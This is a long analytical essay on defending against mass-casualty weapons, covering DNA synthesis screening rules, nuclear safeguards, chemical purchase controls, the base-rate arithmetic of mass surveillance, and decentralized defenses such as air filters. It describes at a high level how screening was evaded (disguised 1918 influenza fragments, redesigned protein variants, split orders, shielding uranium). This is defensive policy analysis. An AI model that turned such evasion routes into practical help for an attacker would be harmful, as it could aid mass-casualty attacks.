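Monitoring sewers and airports detects an infection that is already spreading, so it gives more warning time but doesn't help police catch an attacker beforehand, unless the attacker's trial run infected somebody. Montague argues that the maker of a new organism would have to test it under realistic conditions, which implies that such trials might be visible.

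Defenders on the internet can monitor places that innocent users hardly ever contact. They reserve a block of addresses that no real computer uses and record whatever arrives, or they set up decoy machines that look vulnerable. If the sensors cover one address in 256 and a worm probes 1,000 random addresses a second from each infected machine, each of those machines will hit the sensors about four times a second, so defenders can detect the worm almost at once. Decoys can also capture an attacker's new tools before they are widely used. But an attacker who has chosen a single victim need never touch a decoy, and the machine that does touch one often belongs to an innocent person and has been taken over by the attacker.

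### Nuclear plants and cargo

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that governments keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras to watch equipment. They aim to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium have gone missing, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

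Measurement alone cannot always show whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also need seals and cameras. Undeclared sites have been the larger weakness. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had reported. The International Atomic Energy Agency later made more use of dust samples, because enrichment scatters particles that are hard to clean up. Samples from Iran's plant at Natanz in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, though much of it was later found to have come from Pakistan on imported equipment.

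Safeguards work as well as they do because making fissile material requires large industrial facilities. A stolen lump of it is much harder to find. Highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and modest shielding can hide it from the detectors that screen lorries and shipping containers at many ports. ABC News shipped a cylinder of depleted uranium into the United States in 2002 and again in 2003, and customs officers missed it both times. The test was imperfect because depleted uranium cannot make a bomb.

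The detectors also react to cat litter, ceramic tiles and patients who have recently had certain medical scans. When an alarm sounds, officers use a second instrument to check for the distinctive radiation energies of weapons material. Nuclear material in transit gives off a distinctive but weak signal, and guarding it at sites governments already know about is more reliable than searching for it afterwards.

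### Suspicious purchases

Ingredients for home-made explosives are easy to see but have many innocent uses. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair, and ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer. The European Union restricted such chemicals after a series of bombings, and its current rules, Regulation 2019/1148, have applied since February 2021. Members of the public need a licence from their country to buy or keep the most dangerous ones above set concentrations. Professional buyers must explain their trade and what they want the chemical for. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use or who wants an unusual amount. Sellers must also report large thefts and disappearances.

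A supplier's report of a suspicious order can be enough to stop an attack. In February 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about an odd order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. The freight company where he meant to collect the package had also called the police. Agents searched his flat and found other bomb ingredients and notes about targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. Nobody had been watching him. The case depended on employees at both companies finding the order strange, and it doesn't show how often employees miss such orders. It is also impossible to count the people who gave up because a shop refused to serve them.

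DNA orders are more distinctive. A laboratory that wants a stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company that makes it. Hardly anyone has a good reason to order large parts of a smallpox genome, and those who do work at known institutions. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private firms wrote software to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and DNA companies could use it voluntarily by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). When the software flags an order, staff ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

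Voluntary screening has performed poorly against people who tried to get round it. In an FBI-approved test, Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes how researchers also used protein-design software to produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch, and then patched the tools.

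*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds such work. By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that attackers cannot tell which suppliers are lax.

The 90 per cent goal would not be enough by itself. An attacker who picked suppliers at random, and lost nothing when one refused, would have a better than even chance of success within seven tries. If suppliers reported every refusal to the police, the police would probably investigate the attacker after the first or second. Reporting refused orders therefore protects people more than silently cancelling them.

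### What the law required in late 2026

The United States came closest to compulsory DNA screening on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a policy for laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. These laboratories may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more units of genetic code with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Suppliers must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' own word that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

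Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA, which would let them bypass DNA suppliers. Under the new policy, laboratories may buy only machines that run only jobs a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Companies, individuals and laboratories that take no federal money can still buy from anybody. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. This helps explain why manufacturers have asked to be regulated. Leaders of American synthetic DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a public letter calling for a screening law, according to FAI's *In Support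 of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty to private buyers, but neither had passed by mid-November.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but does not require them to. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without making DNA from scratch. Esvelt worries that somebody could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole.

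No law in Europe requires screening. Britain has had official guidance since 2024, and The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed as a proposal in April. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread partly without treaties, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

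RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), partly funded by Sentinel Bio, compares three ways of extending screening. It estimates annual net benefits of €193 million from voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion from a condition on research grants, and about €4.6 billion from a general legal duty. These totals depend on uncertain assumptions about how often rare disasters happen and how many of them screening would avert. The ranking is more believable than the totals because attackers refused by one supplier can go to any that remains lax, so closing the last gaps is worth more than closing the first. RAND Europe allows for determined attackers who order from outside the EU, and expects the duty to work mainly by stopping casual attempts and forcing determined people to try more often.

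### Logs and pooled clues

Internet providers and AI companies keep records of how people use their services, and AI companies report finding attempted misuse in theirs. These records can reveal more about a person than a chemical order does, including illnesses, political opinions and passing curiosity. They can also show an attacker's intention before the attacker buys anything.

Analysts at RAND have proposed pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. According to ScholarPeer, they argue that signs each party alone would dismiss as noise could form a pattern when combined. Suppose each of three signs turns up in one innocent person in a thousand. If the signs were unrelated, all three would turn up in one in a billion. But they are related, because a virologist might well order viral DNA, buy the equipment and ask an AI system about viruses. Most false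 alarms from pooling would therefore involve scientists who work on defenses.

A government that pools companies' records could also go from monitoring transactions to something closer to surveillance of everyone who buys laboratory supplies. If three companies each hold one fact about a customer, an agency that combines those facts has a file on that customer.

Once police have a suspect's name, they can watch that person closely under a warrant, which democracies have long accepted. The name may come from a supplier or a friend. In the research Righetti cites, about a fifth of the lone attackers had told somebody details of the plan.

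### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

If evidence from the environment, shops or logs doesn't identify anyone, the state has to look for suspects among everybody. Suppose 1,000 out of one billion people are plotters, the same share as in the earlier example. Software that watches everyone for a year flags 99 per cent of the plotters and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

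The software is very accurate by ordinary standards. It produces so many false alarms because plotters are so rare, as the odds show:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of plotters flagged ÷ share of innocent people flagged)

The odds that a given person is a plotter are about one to a million before the flag. The flag multiplies them by 990, to about one to a thousand.

Bostrom's frightened public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every genuine plotter, but even they would find this ratio ten times too high. The detention policy he describes has nearly the same limit, because it applies to anyone more than 1 per cent likely to attempt such an attack, and about 99 of every 100 people just over that line would be innocent. To meet this standard, the software could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

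How a state treats the people it flags matters as much as how many it flags. If each case took an officer one day, 4,500 officers could handle a million cases in a year, and a state of a billion people could easily afford that many officers. But imprisoning a million people would be a catastrophe of its own. Bostrom mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment and materials, though that is possible only if the materials are something a shop can refuse to sell.

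The example makes the software look too good in two ways. First, it assumes an error rate of 0.1 per cent for the whole year. If the rate were 0.1 per cent a day and the errors were random, about 30 per cent of innocent people would be falsely flagged at least once a year. Second, it leaves out the harm from the ten plotters the software misses. If half of them succeeded, five cities would still be lost each year. A more sensitive setting would catch some of the ten but flag more innocent people.

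### How a distinctive material changes the odds

Now suppose the weapon needs a substance that only 10,000 of the billion people have an honest reason to buy. If all 1,000 plotters try to buy it, there are 11,000 buyers, with ten innocent people for each plotter. Police could visit every buyer without watching anyone else. If they first ran the same test on the buyers alone, it would flag 990 plotters and about ten innocent people.

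Visiting buyers keeps its advantage even if plotters are much rarer. If there were only ten, software that watched everybody would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter it found. Visiting all the buyers would mean visiting 1,000 innocent people for each plotter, and a visit is much easier to bear than being watched by a camera.

Plotters who know about the checks will try to avoid them, perhaps by stealing the substance, using a real company's name or finding a supplier in a country that does not check. Bostrom raises this last problem about laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, where a lack of global coordination lets bad actors "shop around" for weaker rules. Some of these methods also leave detectable signs, which is why the EU's chemical rules cover thefts. The calculation shows only what a distinctive material makes possible, and police still depend on plotters passing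 through a point that somebody monitors.

### When only people are left to watch

Besides materials, investigators can detect a workshop by its size, heat, waste or smell, and they can detect any test the weapon needs. Seismic stations around the world detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was probably smaller than a kiloton.

A technology pushes a society towards watching people only when its materials are everyday, its workspace is ordinary and its tests leave no trace. All three conditions must hold, because police can look for a single strong, distinctive trace instead of watching people. Real nuclear bombs fail the first two by a wide margin. Bostrom's imaginary bomb meets all three, since it can be made in a kitchen from household goods and its recipe works without a trial. A virus made from ordered DNA can be produced in an ordinary-looking workspace,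 but the order leaves a trace as long as suppliers screen and attackers need suppliers. Among real technologies, malicious software comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because its author needs only a computer and can test it offline.

Even if preparing an attack leaves no trace outside the home, a vaccine or a patch may make policing unnecessary, and the preparation may leave only a faint trace inside the home.

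### Adding a signature on purpose

Adding a marker can make a substance easier to detect. Gas companies add a smell to natural gas, which has none, so that people notice leaks. Under a 1991 treaty, manufacturers put a chemical marker in plastic explosives so that dogs and vapour detectors can find them.

Licensing can make a sign of preparation more distinctive. Before the EU restricted strong hydrogen peroxide, having a bottle at home was weak evidence of anything. Now an unlicensed owner is breaking the law, so police who find a bottle have a reason to ask questions. The same idea applies to equipment, as with benchtop DNA machines that need authorization before they run. Bostrom goes further and proposes that a few closely monitored companies make all DNA to order, which would make any private machine suspicious.

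Some tags help only after an attack. Switzerland requires manufacturers to add particles to their explosives so that investigators can identify the maker after a blast. The particles may help convict a bomber, but they would not deter people in the apocalyptic residual or help anyone stop them beforehand.

The reply is strongest for a material that few companies make and most people can do without. People can bleach their hair with weaker peroxide, for example, but they cannot do without metal. Old stock also remains after a ban, like the broken glass in Bostrom's story and the benchtop machines already in laboratories. An attacker may also be able to make an unmarked version at home.

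A government also has to know which material to mark. It can regulate the ingredients of known explosives and the genomes of known viruses, and it can monitor DNA synthesis in general because so much work in biology relies on it. If somebody discovered a dangerous new use for an ordinary substance, the existing supply would contain no marker when the recipe came out. The time needed to mark it would then depend on how quickly people used up what they already had.

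## Countermeasures that work without identifying the attacker

Even when an attacker leaves no trace, people may be able to limit the damage. A filter that removes viruses from a school's air works as well against a terrorist's virus as against a natural one, and nobody has to know which it is. If such protection were good enough, a society could do without preventive policing no matter how many people wanted to attack it.

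Some countermeasures need a central authority. Only a government can run a missile shield, for example, but anybody can buy a mask. A countermeasure is decentralized to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- People, firms or local bodies can adopt it themselves.
- It protects whoever adopts it.
- It helps them even if others do not adopt it.
- It does not depend on knowing who the attacker is.

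The second condition gives people a reason to adopt the measure, and the third means they need not wait for their neighbours to agree.

### Six kinds of protection

| Measure | Can people adopt it themselves? | Does it protect the adopter? | Does it help if others do not adopt it? | Does it work without knowing the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | They can take it, but few can make it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but somebody must know the germ |
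| Indoor air filtration | Yes | Yes, inside the building | Yes | Yes |
| Mask | Yes | Yes, if it fits | Yes | Yes |
| Shelter | Yes, if they can afford it | Yes, if they get inside in time | Yes | Yes |
| Moving out of cities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile defense | No | It covers an area, whoever lives there | No | Yes, if the weapon is a missile |

Vaccines depend on manufacturers and on regulators who decide when doctors may use them. Buterin wants to reduce that dependence. *d/acc* opens with an imagined pandemic in 2042, in which any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks.

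Air filters can remove germs without anyone knowing which germs are present. Suppose fresh air replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour, and a portable filter cleans four more roomfuls an hour. The room then loses airborne germs three times as fast, so if the air is well mixed, their concentration settles at a third of what it would be without the filter. The filter protects a child much less if a neighbour coughs in her face, and it does nothing against germs that spread through food or touch.

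People can store masks for years, but they have to know when to put them on. In the 2042 story, people carry pocket air testers that beep when they detect the virus. Warning matters even more for shelters. A shelter can protect a family from radioactive fallout, but if a bomb goes off without warning, only those already inside escape the blast. Making villages self-sufficient may save more people. Buterin argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from the collapse of supply chains, so villages that produced their own power and food would be much safer.

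Moving out of cities meets all four conditions but would be a disaster. A bomb that destroys 10 square kilometres kills 100,000 people at a density of 10,000 per square kilometre, but only 1,000 at a density of 100. Spreading four billion city dwellers out to that lower density would take 40 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of all the land on Earth, counting deserts and ice. So a measure can be fully decentralized and still be unacceptable to almost everyone.

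### What decides whether protection is enough

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for conquest as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour.

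The ratio of defenders' spending to an attacker's is less useful when one person attacks a whole society, because the society is so much richer. Buterin guessed in 2024 that many neglected defenses against disease would need at most $5 billion of public money. If an attacker can equip a laboratory for $50,000, defenders would spend 100,000 times as much, but that is about 60 cents per person worldwide. Defenders also need not pay again for each attacker, since a filter that stops one airborne germ will stop the next.

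Three other factors often matter more than cost. The first is coverage, meaning how many people or places need the protection before it works. The second is the delay before the protection exists, which is zero for a filter already running and months for a vaccine against a new virus. The third is what happens when something gets through. Protection elsewhere doesn't help a city that a bomb has reached, whereas an outbreak may die out if a virus infects a few people in a well-protected population.

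### The epidemic threshold

At the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune, each case infects an average of *R*₀ other people. If countermeasures cut transmission by a share *r*, each case infects *R*₀ × (1 − *r*) people, and the outbreak shrinks when that number is below one. This requires

*r* > 1 − 1/*R*₀

If each case infects three others, transmission must fall by more than two thirds for the outbreak to shrink. At exactly two thirds, each case would infect one other person and the outbreak would stay the same size.

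The last column of the table gives the share of people who would need a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of transmission if there were no other measures.

| People each case infects | Fall in transmission needed | Vaccine coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 3 | 67 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 6 | 83 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 18 | 94 per cent | More than everyone |

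The last row describes the "super plague" that Buterin imagines in a 2024 podcast interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*. It kills 45 per cent of the people it infects, and each case infects 18 others, about as many as measles at its most contagious. Vaccinating everybody with a 90 per cent effective vaccine would not stop it, so people would need to combine several measures.

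When measures work independently, their effects multiply. Suppose filters cut transmission by 40 per cent, masks by 30 per cent and staying home when ill by 30 per cent. Together they leave 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29 per cent of it. A virus that would have spread from each case to three other people then spreads to 0.88 on average and dies out, though none of the measures would have stopped it alone. Against the super plague, the same measures leave 5.3 new infections per case. Four measures that each halved transmission would still leave 1.1, so stopping it would take a fifth.

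The reductions from masks, staying at home and filters can't simply be multiplied together if the same cautious people adopt all three. In Buterin's 2042 story, about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough because filters already run nearly everywhere. Even if those people never caught or spread the virus, each case among the other 40 per cent would still infect 40 per cent as many people as before, so the outbreak would shrink only if filters had already brought infections per case below 2.5. Buterin describes the disease as perhaps five times worse than Covid. If that means each case would have infected 15 people, the filters must have removed more than five sixths of transmission on their own. He offers the story as an illustration and gives no measurements to support it.

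Protection that falls short of the threshold still helps. If people cut transmission by half when each case infects three others, the doubling time rises from three days to about eight, the same slowdown that gained 104 days in the earlier example of a fast epidemic. In the simplest model, where everybody mixes with everybody, the share of people who eventually catch the disease falls from 94 to 58 per cent, provided the measures stay in place. The outcome would still be catastrophic if the disease killed 45 per cent of those it infected.

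### How more investment can favour defense

The balance between attack and defense can depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest equal and growing amounts, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

In their model of an invasion, an army can attack at any of ten points along a border. The defender does not know which, so he spreads his forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates his. Each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit he overcomes. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With two units each, 1.2 units break through. With four, only 0.8 of a unit does, and with five, none does, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to stop a full attacking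 unit.

The same pattern appears when both sides search for flaws in software and the defender fixes the ones he finds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds its flaws at random. If each finds 10, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender has missed. That average rises to 25 if each finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if each finds them all. This calculation leaves out any new flaws added in the meantime.

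Garfinkel and Dafoe give four properties that are together enough to produce this pattern, though it can also arise without all of them:

- An attack fails wherever the defender has provided full cover.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with much weaker cover.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real harm if it succeeds at any.

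Missile defense probably lacks the second property. A crowd of interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a solid wall around the target. In the simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use for a ship under attack,

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *A* is the number of missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits. Suppose *P* is 0.7 and *Q* is 0.9. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors give 0.8 hits on average, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors give 8. The defender needs about 400 interceptors to bring that average back below one, so ten times as many missiles require twenty times as many interceptors. If one hit would destroy a city, the defender cannot keep up with an attacker who keeps adding missiles.

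Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work, but their second property helps distinguish filters from vaccines. The number of shared indoor spaces is large but finite, so a rich society could eventually put filters in nearly all of them, which would work whichever airborne germ an attacker chose. Nobody can stockpile vaccines against every possible germ, because their number has no practical limit. A reader's comment on *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, mentions an expert's fear of "pandemic Maginot lines". The German army went around the Maginot Line, a chain of French fortifications, in 1940, and an attacker might get around vaccines for a few known diseases in the same way.

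The post also argues that broad protection could deter attackers by making an attack pointless. This might work even on some members of the apocalyptic residual, who are not afraid of prison. Many of them still want their attack to succeed, and fewer might try if they expected it to fail.

### Buterin's argument for defense

Buterin proposed d/acc in November 2023, and *d/acc* restated it in January 2025. He argues that defensive technology protects freedom as well as lives. Switzerland kept its independence and decentralized government partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, even when the Nazis surrounded it, and the sea protected Britain. Buterin thinks people on the Mongolian steppe, where nothing stopped an army on horseback, had to conquer or be conquered, and that such conditions breed despotism. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule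 by the strongest.

If Buterin is right, better defenses make preventive policing less necessary and people less willing to accept it. He says, for example, that the faster we can make vaccines, the less reason there is to go after people who spread a disease, and the more secure computers are, the less reason there is to invade people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker.

The historical evidence for the political claim is thin, since a few well-chosen countries can illustrate it but not test it. Easy defense can also protect a tyrant. Nobody successfully invaded the island country of Japan during more than two centuries of rule by the Tokugawa shoguns, who banned nearly all foreign travel and most foreign trade. Buterin partly allows for this by saying that he wants defense like Switzerland's and not like the castles of feudal lords, so it matters who controls the defenses as well as how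 strong they are.

The economist Glen Weyl told Big Think that the category of defensive technology does not hold together, asking "Defensive of who, from what?" A government can describe surveillance or censorship as defense. The four conditions partly answer this objection, because a police camera network fails the first one whatever the government calls it. Nielsen worries instead that every technological solution, including protective ones, moves power towards the people who design and build technology. Open-source vaccines and filters would reduce that effect, but most users would still depend on other people's expertise.

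### Whether every domain has to be safe

Buterin has also argued that strong defence in some domains can compensate for an attacker's advantage in another. He points out that although cannons made castles useless, it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

Strong defense in one domain can compensate for weak defense in another when an attacker has to succeed in both to get what he wants. A state that can bomb its neighbor but cannot move an army across the border will not conquer it. Such compensation does not help against somebody who only wants to destroy, because he can attack in whichever domain is least defended. Secure computers do not protect anyone from a lethal infection. Suppose 100 attackers a year spread themselves evenly over five kinds of weapon, and society has a perfect defense against four. Then 20 attacks get through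 if the attackers keep to their original plans, and 100 if they all switch to the fifth weapon.

Better defense in one conflict can make attack easier in another. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes an imaginary country that builds an impenetrable wall against one neighbour. A second neighbour has stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but never used it, for fear that the disease would come back over the border. The wall removes that fear. The example only works if the attacker cares about his own people, so it applies more to states than to the apocalyptic residual. The protection must also be one-sided. A government could attack more safely if it secretly vaccinated its own citizens, but not if it published the vaccine's recipe.

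Moving only part of the way from easy attack to easy defense could also leave states worse off for a time. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm, and concludes that they do best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. A moderate attack advantage requires expensive armies to keep the peace, and the wars that do break out are large. The model covers governments that respond to costs, so it is weak evidence about lone attackers.

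In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider whether a world where terrorists have powerful AI could rely on defensive technology. That technology would have to block every weapon of mass destruction, which they call "a very strong requirement". They expect some weapons, biological ones in particular, to be much easier to build than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

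Barnett and Scher's requirement follows if attackers can switch weapons freely and one success with any weapon would be intolerable. It is too strict for weapons that do limited harm, since a society only has to keep the total harm from these tolerable. It also applies only to a society that relies on defensive technology alone. Uranium bombs have no good countermeasure, but controls on uranium have so far kept them out of private hands. A society needs some adequate protection in every domain, which could be a filter for one weapon and a guarded material for another. Barnett and Scher also suggest controlling the supply of dangerous technology, though they think this would take much more government involvement. Their forecast about biological weapons is a judgement, and they do not compare the costs of attack and defense in detail.

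In July 2025 Buterin restated his view in a reply to *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. He wrote that defence should "armor the sheep" more than it hunts the wolves, and that a powerful AI could turn a central system of control into a weapon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, agreed that armour is better where there is a choice. But he pointed out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. Buterin had accepted the same limit when he first proposed d/acc in November 2023, writing that he did not want a world where everyone had to wear body armour. They disagree mainly about how many future weapons will be similarly impractical to protect everyone against.

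### Who pays for protection

Even a cheap and effective defense may not get built. Buterin complained in the 2024 interview that nearly everyone agrees filters are a good idea but few people install them. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and that markets supply too little of such goods. He adds that Buterin does not really specify how markets would have to change.

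Suppose a filter costs an office owner $1,000 a year. It saves the owner $600 in sick days and everybody else $2,000, because staff who stay well do not infect their families or strangers on the train. The filter is worth $2,600 in all, but the owner would lose $400 by installing it. A subsidy of slightly more than $400 would change the decision.

Vaccination has a similar problem near the epidemic threshold. When nearly enough people are immune, the disease is already becoming rare, so the next person gains less from an injection and has more reason to skip it. People deciding individually may therefore stop just short of the coverage that would end the outbreak. A measure can meet all four conditions for decentralized defense and still need some collective push, because the conditions don't guarantee that adopters benefit enough to make adoption worthwhile, only that they benefit.

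Nielsen favours developing new financial instruments to pay for public goods, and also discusses the economists' standard remedy of taxing activities that harm other people. *d/acc* proposes making owners liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. The threat of liability is weaker for small firms, which could not pay for a catastrophe and would go bankrupt. Buterin also wants decentralized ways of funding open-source projects, because technology that avoids central control is hard to sell in the usual ways.

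Upkeep is a further cost. Big Think asks who repairs a distributed system when it breaks, and filters in a million buildings would need replacing every year, even in years without an epidemic. Fire safety offers a precedent. Nielsen notes that fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and suitable laws. Governments pay for the brigades through taxes and make owners meet building codes, without needing to know who might be planning arson. They could require filters in the same way, and would need to inspect only the buildings.

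## Which combinations of properties leave only preventive policing

Vetting, guarded materials, filters and patches each make preventive policing unnecessary against some weapons. Anyone who claims that a particular weapon leaves no other defense has to show that all of these fail against it, and that policing would succeed. The full claim needs six premises:

1. Many people could carry out the attack, and nobody can list them in advance or keep the materials from them.
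2. Their attacks would do more harm than the society could absorb.
3. No countermeasure, whether people install it beforehand or use it within the warning time, would make the harm bearable.
4. Preparing the attack leaves no distinctive signature that inspectors could detect without watching people.
5. Some of those able to attack would do so whatever the penalty.
6. Close watching would reveal nearly all preparations soon enough for police to stop them.

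If all six premises hold for a weapon, a society must police nearly everyone or suffer more harm than it can bear. The argument fails if any one of them is false.

The premises about materials and signatures are related. A scarce ingredient makes both doubtful, because it limits how many people can make the weapon and buying it leaves a trace. Household ingredients make both more likely to hold.

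### Policing can be the last resort and still fail

The first five premises concern whether a society needs preventive policing, meaning that nothing else would protect it. Only the premise about close watching addresses whether policing would work. The failure of vaccines and deterrence is no evidence that police could catch somebody who assembles a bomb in ten minutes.

A society that needs policing but cannot make it work can only try to prevent the discovery, if nobody has made it yet, or accept the loss and try to make sure some people survive. If policing would work but the society does not need it, the government can compare its cost and dangers with those of filters or licences.

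Bostrom rules out the alternatives before he asks whether ubiquitous surveillance is feasible. He concludes that it "may thus be necessary" for a Type-1 vulnerability. Barnett and Scher list the conditions under which surveillance could work as an open research question.

Some readers think the need for surveillance follows from Bostrom's definitions alone. This argument came up in the online discussion of *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok that defends political liberty and unrestricted technological progress. Tabarrok wrote that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against a Type-1 weapon, because vaccines, drugs or protective equipment could protect people instead. A commenter replied that a Type-1 weapon devastates civilization by default, so anyone who assumes such a weapon has already assumed that protective equipment will not prevent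 the devastation.

The definition of a Type-1 vulnerability covers only what would happen if the world carried on as it is. Suppose a vaccine against some virus would work, but no company would pay to develop it. The virus could then count as a Type-1 vulnerability, yet governments could remove the danger by paying for the vaccine. For policing to be the only defense, there must be no countermeasure that could work, including any that nobody currently plans to provide.

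### Four imagined weapons

The table applies the premises to three of Bostrom's cases and to Nielsen's imaginary planet, where oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium sands.

| Premise | Easy nukes | Moderately easy nukes | Moderately easy bio-doom | Magnesium planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people could do it | Yes | Partly, since it takes five people | Partly, since it takes five people | Yes, once they know the chemistry |
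| The harm is too great to absorb | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| No countermeasure works | Yes, unless people abandon cities | Yes, unless people abandon cities | Yes, by assumption | Probably |
| Preparations leave no distinctive signature | Yes | Probably not | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Some attackers cannot be deterred | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close watching would stop nearly all attacks | Unknown | Probably | Possibly | No |
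| Result | Policing is the only defense, if it works | Policing would help, but other defenses may do | Policing is the only defense if there is no signature | Policing fails |

Bostrom does not say how long an easy nuclear bomb takes to build, so the table leaves open whether police could stop someone from building one. If it took weeks, they would have a reasonable chance. His "very easy" version takes an afternoon, so police might not reach a remote farmhouse in time.

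The moderately easy bomb would not do enough harm to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, since he expects most cities to escape. A government that refused to lose even one city would set a lower threshold. But five people who spend a year on a bulky device have many chances to make a mistake or talk to somebody, so detectives working from tips might stop most such groups without watching the rest of the population.

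One successful attack with the biological weapon would kill billions. If ten teams tried each year and half would succeed unless stopped, police would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 500 to keep the yearly risk under 1 per cent. Any alternative has to meet the same standard. If a team must order something distinctive, suppliers can screen for it, but screening that catches nine orders in ten would let far too many through. Whether preventive policing is the only option depends more on the weapon's ingredients, which Bostrom does not specify, than on anything he does specify.

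On the magnesium planet, anyone with oxygen could start the fire in a moment, and one fire would be enough. The first person to light it might be a chemist who meant no harm, and officers watching would see an ordinary experiment. Once people understood the danger, the state could ban making oxygen, a distinctive act on a planet that has almost none, but it would have to find every hidden apparatus. Strips cleared of sand might save part of the planet. Otherwise the inhabitants' best hope is never to try the experiment, and they have no reason to avoid it until they know the chemistry.

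### Changing one property of easy nukes

Easy nukes satisfy all the premises about need, so changing one property at a time brings back a particular defense:

- If the bomb also needed a gram of some metal that only three refineries produce, governments could guard the refineries.
- If the explosion killed ten people instead of destroying a city, 500 successful attacks a year would kill 5,000. That is about 1 per cent of the world's murders, and countries would rely on ambulances, courts and ordinary police.
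- If the device hummed loudly for two days before exploding, people could leave and bomb-disposal teams could go in.
- If testing the circuit gave off an unusual radio pulse, rooftop sensors could locate it without identifying anyone else.
- If every would-be bomber wanted to stay alive and out of prison, the threat of punishment would work, provided that investigators could identify the bomber after the explosion.

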